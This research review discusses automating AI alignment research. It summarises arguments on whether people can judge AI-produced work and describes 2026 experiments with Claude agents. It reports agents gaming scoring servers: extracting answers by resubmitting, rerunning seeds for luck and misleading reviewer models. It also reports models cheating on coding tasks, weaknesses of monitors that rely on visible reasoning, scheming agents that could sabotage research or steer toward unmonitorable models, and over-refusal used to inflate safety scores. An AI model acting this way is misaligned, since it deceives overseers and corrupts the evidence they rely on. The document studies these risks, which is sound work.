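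Such lists are better at preserving human authorization than human direction-setting. A large training run is a single event that someone can refuse to approve, while a research direction often emerges from hundreds of small choices. One practical way to restrict those choices would be to limit how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion, a quantity that Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring. Agents could then explore ideas that need little computing power but would need a person's approval to pursue one that needs a lot. That person would still have to think about the request, because people tend to accept the recommended option when others have prepared the choices.

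### A taste that people cannot follow

Leike's plan assumes that people will understand the work of a human-level automated researcher when they read it, because alignment is their own field. Its taste in research ideas may be harder to understand. Experienced researchers often can't say exactly why an idea looks promising, because their judgment comes from years of seeing other ideas succeed and fail. Agents that produce many papers' worth of work in a week could build up far more of this experience than any person. They might then choose ideas well for reasons nobody could follow. A company would have to accept choices it couldn't check, or reject them and lose much of the agents' benefit.

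A good track record would help where results are measurable. Researchers could ask an agent to rank twenty experiments, then run them all and see whether the highest-ranked ones did best. They couldn't use this method to check an agent's predictions about whether a safety method will still work on a much more capable model, at least not before someone has built that model.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned agent that sets research directions could steer a company towards the kinds of model that are hardest to monitor. If the company were used to following hunches it didn't understand, this would look like another one. Even after agents become better at choosing directions, people therefore have a reason to keep choosing some themselves, or at least to insist on justifications they can check, although the competitive pressure would make this difficult.

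## The view that people cannot reliably judge AI-produced alignment research

Anyone who manages AI agents doing alignment research, or decides that the agents no longer need a manager, has to be able to recognise good research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people often won't be able to. In their scenario, a company automates alignment research with agents that never try to sabotage it and reviews the results in good faith, but still ends up with a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

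Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that works in rounds. A company builds agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirms that they are not scheming. Those agents help produce the overall safety assessment of a slightly more capable generation, which then helps assess the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. The plan could fail because scheming agents sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then the company would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider a company that has failed but believes it has succeeded.

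### Why the errors might be harder to see

Human researchers misjudge things too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. They corrected the mistake because they kept testing ideas that depended on it. This kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. In alignment it could come too late, because researchers may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after a misaligned model has been deployed.

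That would be a problem even if people did all the research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect it to be worse when agents do the work.

Probably the most important reason for doubting reviewers' judgment is that developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Suppose a set of studies contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 80% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones, so they find 45 and miss 55. Training on their verdicts then removes nine tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. At the same detection rates, reviewers now find 9 and miss 46. The number of errors they find has fallen by 80%, but the number they miss has fallen by only about 16%, so the research seems to have improved more than it has. Bowkis and colleagues think this training could also make the remaining errors harder to spot over time.

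Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so they could also infer a test's purpose from wording that no reviewer would check. Some of these mistakes are easy to fix once noticed, and reviewers can keep a list of them. But if developers also use the list to train agents, the remaining mistakes will again be ones that aren't on it.

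Agents' errors are also more likely to coincide, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Agents produce a lot of research, which means more errors in total and more pressure to review quickly. An assessment that draws on hundreds of studies also has more hidden connections among those studies than one that draws on ten.

Finally, the research may come to depend on arguments that people can't follow, either because the concepts are too unfamiliar or because the agents have learned rules of thumb from more data than anyone could read. Leike expects people to understand human-level work in their own field, and he may be right about the next few models. But Bowkis and colleagues are considering solutions for superintelligence, to which his expectation doesn't apply.

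This argument has fairly little measurement behind it. Current models do produce convincing but false proofs and oversell unfinished work, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. They also say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They conclude that AI-generated alignment research *could* contain more errors after review than human research does, but nobody has yet compared the two.

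### Ten studies and one assumption

The earlier example of three tests with a shared blind spot showed that correct results can add up to an overconfident assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a larger case in which ten papers each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how much the shared theory matters.

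Suppose ten studies test whether a model is scheming, and all ten find that it isn't. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose the studies share a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and they are wrong only if it is. Then they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. In that case, the ten studies provide no more evidence than one would, and neither would a hundred more of the same kind.

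Real studies would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shared theory has only a 1% chance of being false, and separate mistakes raise each study's total chance of error to 10%. The chance that all ten are wrong is still about 1%, which is a hundred million times the figure for independent studies. If a reviewer removed every separate mistake from the ten papers, the risk of error in each would fall by about nine tenths, but the risk that the overall conclusion is wrong would hardly change.

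Agreement between the studies doesn't help much either. If each had an independent 10% chance of error, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time, whereas they would always agree if they were all right or all wrong together. Unanimous results are therefore almost three times as likely when the errors are fully shared as when they are independent, although most readers would find unanimity reassuring.

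Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to read a model's internal states. Links are harder to see when reviewers share a bias, or when a group of papers depend on one another even though no two of them do. Links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would be undermined at the same time.

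Language models that act as judges offer a measured parallel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten such models choose the better of two responses and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A group of *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* is usually treated as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For ten judges, that is about 3.5, and with the same correlation it would stay below five however many judges were added.

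Stronger models did worse on this measure. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This weakens the case for having another company's model check an agent's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, so using another company's model may still help, but Hossain and colleagues saw almost no difference. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven.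 These judges were comparing pairs of responses, which is much simpler than assessing a safety study, so the exact figures probably don't apply to that task.

A company could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key studies. But if an agent picks them, the company has to trust the agent's view of which studies matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, though these networks can only include links that somebody has thought of.

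### From research lead to funding body

Bowkis and colleagues describe how the human role would change as automation advances. Early on, people set the targets and the broad directions. Agents optimise against those targets, build test environments and monitor other models. People then assemble the safety assessment, perhaps by something as informal as a survey of research staff. They also make judgements like those the deception project required, such as whether a result holds outside the experiment.

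Later, agents invent the measures and whole approaches to research, and they increasingly write the safety assessments. These look familiar at first but gradually shift towards concepts that people don't use. People still evaluate the results, give general direction and allocate resources, a role that Bowkis and colleagues compare to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

Designing measures is particularly risky to hand over to an AI agent. If an agent designs a flawed score for honesty, every later study that optimises against it inherits the flaw.

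In the late role, as in the manager's job described earlier, the person still reads reports and decides what to fund, but agents now make most of the judgements on which the conclusion depends. The comparison with a funding body also makes the role look somewhat easier than it is. A funder can survive many bad grants because other scientists eventually find the mistakes, and it can consult independent specialists. A company assessing its next model may not get a second chance, and the best specialists available to it may be copies of the agents that did the work.

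### Judging the work and judging its source

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Funding bodies rarely repeat an applicant's experiments and rely heavily on what they know about the applicant. Carlsmith thinks people can judge AI researchers partly in the same way. Most judgements combine both kinds of evaluation. For example, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

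Researchers rely partly on trust when they read a colleague's paper, because they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to think so of an AI agent. Carlsmith accepts that this makes it more important to check an agent's output directly, and that experts already disagree about which human alignment research is any good.

People can still gather evidence about the process. If they can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level 3. They can also examine the agent's internal states for signs of deception. The first method fails if the agent is scheming, since it might do honest work at level 2 only because people can check it there. Internal evidence may be harder to fake, but Carlsmith thinks a capable enough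 schemer might fake it too.

His other main reply is that much of alignment research is not especially hard to judge. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they look at whether a score improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts.
- In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to settle the matter by the time they need an answer, so they can only think and argue about it.

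Whether research counts as conceptual here doesn't depend on how difficult its ideas are. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

The deception project from earlier contains all three. Checking whether false reports fell from 29% to 4% only requires reading a number. Working out why they fell is normal science, because each explanation predicts a different result in the next experiment. Whether the result is much evidence about a future model with a concealed plan is, for now, a conceptual question.

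People have a good record of judging normal science, and Carlsmith expects them to do about as well with experimental alignment research. Conditions are in some ways better than in biology, since researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model and repeat experiments quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose their problem partly because its results are easier to check. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and argue that their task is safer because they judge methods against benchmarks fixed in advance, although a few of their agents tried to cheat.

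Carlsmith is much less confident about conceptual work, where people have often had long disagreements that nobody can resolve. He proposes automating the experimental work and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people find them. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers will mostly take more experiments like the current ones, without major conceptual advances.

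This answers part of the argument. Normal science has a good record largely because scientists had time to find their mistakes. An alignment team has that time when it makes a claim about a model it can already test safely, where a wrong result wastes a few weeks, but not when it makes a claim about how the next model will behave once deployed. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, and building one is among the tasks that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

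### Rewarding how agents reach their conclusions

Josh Clymer's essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) responds to a worry he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two long-standing critics of plans to automate alignment. The worry is that if people don't know how to do the research, they will train agents on their own bad opinions and get those opinions back in a more polished form.

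Clymer would have graders score how an agent reaches its conclusion, including whether it changes its mind sensibly when it sees new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would avoid questions on which they already have strong views, so they might ask how student loan policy affects university enrolment but not whether guns should be legal. The developer would train several agents under slightly different conditions, then ask the whole group important questions, such as whether to deploy a model. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate before giving a combined answer.

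He wants developers to test whether this works. They could withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data, then see whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later findings, including the alignment research of 2020 to 2025. He argues that the developer should defer to the agents if they reach better conclusions than people would, even if they aren't perfect.

The proposal only works if the agents are "not egregiously misaligned", by which Clymer means that they mostly try to do their job, as most human employees do. They must also stay that way as the research becomes harder, perhaps by watching one another for signs of drift. He calls possible misalignment the idea's main weakness and thinks safety researchers should concentrate on ruling it out.

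One commenter on the essay said that critics who talk about "slop" mean work with subtle faults that is hard to tell from good work, not work that is obviously bad. The commenter found that correcting such faults in mathematics or unusual code took longer than starting from scratch. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle faults would find them, to the extent that people can identify them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can, because human judgement on the hardest tasks is wrong in a consistent direction.

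The commenter also objected that agents trained to look well behaved will look well behaved whatever their goals, and that there are many states between earnest effort and deliberate plotting. Clymer answered that people are messy in the same way and that human institutions still tend to correct themselves. The commenter thought most groups of people told to solve alignment would end up doing something else. An agent might also be able to tell original research from work that people know how to check, and behave differently in each. Withholding enough knowledge from the agent to prevent this could make it useless for much of the research.

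The group of advisers may also provide less protection than it seems to. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, the correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added very little independent information. If Clymer's agents differ only slightly in their training, they may all be wrong at the same time.

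His standard is advice that is better than people's, whereas Bowkis and colleagues want an assessment whose probabilities are accurate the first time. His standard makes sense if the company has to choose between its own judgement and the agents'. But a company can also decide not to deploy, and the best adviser might have to tell it that nobody can yet estimate the risk.

### What would make the judgements more reliable

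The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith, Clymer, and Bowkis and colleagues all think that human approval alone is a poor guide on the hardest questions, and that scheming makes the problem worse. They also consider similar remedies. Bowkis and colleagues name two main candidates, generalisation from easier tasks and scalable oversight. Carlsmith's plan uses both, and Clymer's relies mostly on generalisation. They disagree mainly about how much these methods can achieve.

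To use generalisation, developers train an agent on a task they can grade and hope the skill carries over to one they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns enough to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure something other than honesty, the agent learns to predict that instead. Developers also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because that would require grading the harder task. Models' success at writing doesn't show that skills carry over to tasks people can't grade, since people can recognise good writing and so can train for it.

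Scalable oversight aims to make the hard task itself easier to grade. Developers might split it into smaller questions, or have two agents debate it until a person only has to judge one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues say that some of the smaller questions will still need expert judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next flagship model. They also say that most existing methods assume the answers are easy to combine. In the example of the ten studies, people could correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of being wrong, but a method that treated them as independent would still report a risk of one in ten billion. The methods are also at an early stage, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier company using one in production.

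Companies could also improve human judgement directly by choosing and training reviewers more carefully, or by making agents point out their most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to help but not to be enough.

They propose several experiments to find out how large the problem is. Most need a question that is hard for the people being tested but has a known answer. Researchers could give non-specialists a problem that specialists can grade, then measure how much different kinds of AI assistance improve their answers. They could use research finished after a model's training data ends, and see which combinations of people and agents reach the right result. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them, which would start to show how many errors reviewers miss.

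Another idea is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. People could then examine a handful of papers properly instead of skimming hundreds. A high score wouldn't require the original conclusions to be true, so ten studies built on one false theory could condense into a single study built on the same theory. Reviewers would still benefit from having one study to check for the error instead of ten.

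## What people did in experiments where AI agents ran alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which Claude agents did alignment research with almost no human help once they had started. A program scored the results, which avoids much of the problem of unreliable human reviewers. This setup favours automation, so any work that people still had to do is probably hard to hand over to AI. As with most of the evidence so far, Anthropic was studying its own models.

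### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this with a set-up called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model is the teacher and a larger one is the student. The small model labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. The aim is to train the larger model on those labels so that it does better than its teacher.

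The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared people with AI agents on a task where a model has to pick the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days and reached 0.97, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

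If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The comparison is fairer on cost, since $18,000 would buy 120 hours of human work at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in its August study.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, the score, the models and the data. They needed two models that had a large gap between them but were small enough to train in under two hours. They also tried to remove shortcuts from the data. In a coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone.

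The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for examining a model's internal states or changing how much weight each training example received. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored just under 0.7, a little less than three times the human baseline. A sentence or so of human direction per agent may have made a large difference, although the researchers ran only one team of nine agents in each condition.

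Wen and colleagues saw during development that more detailed instructions made the agents perform worse, though they didn't test this at full scale. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first testing an idea in a small experiment. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worsened their performance. If these effects hold up, someone managing agents should suggest roughly where to look and let the agents plan the work.

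The results transferred only partly. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the result improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the method in the technical write-up had a PGR of only 0.78, so it may not be the one that scored 0.97.

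Wen and colleagues suspect they were at fault, because they tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. The first explanation would be a reason to try again and the second a reason to drop the method, but they couldn't tell from the PGR score which was right.

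The researchers report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent coming up with methods themselves, though they don't say how many hours either would take. Most of the methods were simple, and several came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. A few seemed alien to them. One of these scored each training example partly by whether examples with similar internal representations in the student model had the same label, then trained on the top-scoring half.

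### How the agents gamed the score

The agents sent their answers to a server that returned a PGR score, and they found several ways to raise it without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, the student had to judge whether a proposed answer was right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which worked. They also identified which programs came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

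Other tricks exploited the scoring. Agents could submit as often as they liked, so one agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round of models. Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one answer, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of.

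The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A cap on submissions helped only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research.

Testing on new questions didn't expose the shortcuts in the data either. The most common answer was usually correct for new mathematics problems too, so a method that relied on it still scored well. The method was useless because it didn't use the weak teacher that the experiment was about learning from. The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and kept mathematics and coding for checking whether methods transferred.

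Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and carrying them out to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that people will still need to inspect the results and the methods.

### Ten failures and a shared leaderboard

In August, Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. They gave each failure its own team of agents and a small open model to improve. The teams worked in a loop:

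1. Four agents survey the literature and write a short recipe for each relevant method.
2. Five researcher agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and a shared leaderboard. Each chooses a method and describes it in a "mini-paper" that contains no results.
3. One monitoring model checks the code for banned practices, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checks that the mini-paper matches the code.
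4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes on the leaderboard.

Each agent then starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried. The loop continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

For each benchmark, the program measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes. It then takes the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is hard to score well by improving only some of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, its score is zero.

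The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues ran audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. This is probably the strongest result, because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose the methods. However, the same Claude model both ran the audits and judged them.

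The check for lost abilities rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had only a few hundred questions, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, and in five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

People also had to judge how much to claim from such results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of their study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the reported methods preserved general capability. They later changed this to "largely preserves". They also made the title fit the evidence better by dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which are the ones that already have good tests.

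In a smaller test, closer to what a company might want from automated alignment research, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and took only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the 65% figure. The main experiment had used Petri only for testing.

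### The best of 150 attempts against a first draft

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. They averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

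On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the human proposals. This comparison makes people look worse than they were, because the 20% is an average over proposals from six researchers, while the 85% is an average of the best results that whole teams of agents found. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean the best person closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

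The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The study's team implemented each proposal as written, and a proposal that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. The agents' ideas often failed too, but the agents could see why and try again.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it may be luck. Suppose every method really closes 40% of the gap, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of 150 scores would then be about 48% on average, and the highest of four about 43%.

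The two best ideas on deception, one from a human researcher and one from the agents, were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The human proposal concentrated on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. The researcher had expected some tuning to be necessary and described the proposed settings as starting values. At least on deception, the agents' advantage seems to have come largely from being able to experiment rather than from a better basic idea.

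An eight-hour proposal cost up to $1,200 at the researchers' hourly rate. A team of five agents working for the full 48 hours costs about $960, excluding GPUs, at the study's estimate of $4 per agent-hour.

### Thirty runs that started from a human idea

In a better test of human direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The guided agents had to implement the human idea faithfully before improving it. They could borrow from other methods, and could abandon the idea after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. Everything else was the same, and the two groups performed about equally well.

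The researchers also tested whether giving agents a variety of human ideas would help. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents shared one idea, and seven whose five agents each had a different idea. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea broadened the search at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were mostly trying variations on one family of methods.

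These results are evidence that people add little by suggesting a training method once the problem and the score are fixed. If agents do just as well without the suggestion, a researcher who spends a day writing one is probably wasting her time. The finding might not hold for the best researchers, since the participants may not have been the strongest in the field. The experiment also had only about four runs of each kind per failure, so it could have missed a modest benefit on some failures.

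The experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless. As Chen and colleagues point out, the unguided runs also drew on human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research. It also didn't test broader direction-setting, because people had already chosen the failures, benchmarks and models for both groups. Nobody tested having a researcher follow the work and redirect it as results came in.

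The April experiment seems to show the opposite, since its agents did better with human directions. Those directions were vague areas to explore rather than worked-out methods, which may have made it easier for agents to stay in different areas. The results may also differ because the August agents used a newer model and started with a literature survey. Neither study tested these explanations, and the April result could be partly chance because it compares only two teams.

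Pushing agents away from familiar methods can sometimes help, even when no person supplies the alternative. When Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that another model rated as surprising, their fix for power seeking did much better under Petri, but their fix for sycophancy did worse.

### Who caught the cheating in August

By August, models were doing most of the checking for cheating. The researchers had changed the setup so that agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, which ruled out the April trick of changing one answer at a time. A monitor approved the code before each training run. Afterwards, another monitor scanned the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

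The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, and the researchers didn't report any of them as a winning method.

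The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised, so the real rate could be higher. The monitors rely heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to do this, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most cases, but it warns that future models might not. The model that confirmed the cheating was also the model that did the research, so it could have the same blind spots in both roles.

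In each mini-paper, an agent had to explain its method and why it should work before seeing any results, and it couldn't edit the explanation afterwards. This gives some protection against an agent inventing a convincing reason for a lucky result. The mini-papers also give people something to read, although reading all 1,601 would take about 400 hours at 15 minutes each.

### The work people did beforehand

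People did most of their work before the agents started. They had to decide which failures mattered, and in practice they could choose only those that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents working this way would have nothing to optimise.

The researchers also had to check the benchmarks, reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate. They checked that the answer key was right and that the benchmark differed from the others, ran quickly enough, and provoked the behaviour in question rather than confusing the model. Each of ten failures had three to five benchmarks plus a held-out one, which makes 2,000 to 3,000 items, or roughly 65 to 100 hours of reading at two minutes each. The real figure could be lower, because some of the benchmarks are parts of the same test,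 or higher, because the researchers may have rejected other candidates.

This work mattered more than the human ideas did. Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. Teams working on jailbreaks had a similar problem. Using several benchmarks made the agents look for a more general fix, and the researchers had made that choice before any agent proposed a method.

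The researchers' rules made a similar difference in a separate week-long run on a much larger model, where 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission scored 48, but it failed a check because the model had started refusing harmless requests too often. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two failed the same check. The researchers had added this check in advance because they knew that refusing more requests is an easy way for a model to look safe. Without it, they could have ended up with a less useful model and a misleadingly good score.

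An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), needed fewer prepared materials. Given one example of bad behaviour, an agent invented similar cases, generated training data and adjusted the training. This lowered one model's score on an outside measure of sycophancy from 68% to 42%, but achieved much less on a second model. People still defined the desired behaviour, wrote the judge's instructions and set the targets, which included a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than one percentage point on general ability.

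Chen and colleagues suggest that in future work, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Their results support the first two parts. They didn't test whether people can improve on what the agents find, and it isn't obvious that people can, since the agents can already run and revise experiments cheaply.

People may not keep the job of building benchmarks either. Chen and colleagues want a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents build entire benchmarks, including tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. The study varies how much people contribute to deciding what to measure and how. A person may write a detailed specification and choose the source material, or just state the aim in one sentence. In the fully autonomous version, the agent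 receives only general rules and makes both decisions itself.

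## Whether AI systems can choose research directions

In Anthropic's August experiment, human ideas for training methods made no measurable difference, but people had already chosen the problems. Research also involves larger choices, such as which problems to study.

Suppose false completion reports in the deception project have just fallen from 29% to 4%. Someone has to choose the next step, such as reading transcripts or repeating the training with a different random seed. Someone also has to choose between proposals, such as spending three months on training with admissions of failure or on a probe that detects false reports from a model's internal states. The field also has to set an agenda, which includes deciding how much effort false reports deserve compared with models that conceal plans. A researcher often learns within hours whether a step was good and within months whether a proposal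 was, but she may never find out whether the agenda was right. There is less evidence on how well models choose proposals than on how well they choose steps, and there is least on how well they set agendas.

### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose the next step in a research project better than its own researchers. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos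 Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so the models beat researchers more often here than they would in general. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

To see how much the selection matters, suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and luck decides which has the better idea at any given moment. The model will win 75% of the time in the half of moments where the researcher's ideas were worse, and 25% in the other half. A model could therefore win 64% of detours without being any better than the researchers. Anthropic's two figures average 42%, where equal skill would give 50%, so the models may still have been a little behind. This comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't split its moments into halves, and the 20% covers several models.

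Another weakness is that a judge that knows the answer will tend to favour a suggestion that leads to it, even if that suggestion was an unlikely guess at the time. The 127 strong moments show that the Claude judge doesn't simply prefer whatever a Claude model suggests, but they don't show that it picks the better step. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably more informative than either number alone, because these faults affect both models.

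Jaffe and Sherburn made a fairer comparison by having models and 24 experts work through the same eight problems from the beginning. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

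The models did worse when success was harder to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so it isn't clear how they would have done without it. Alignment researchers often lack a reliable score, so the version with the hidden scoring function is closer to their situation.

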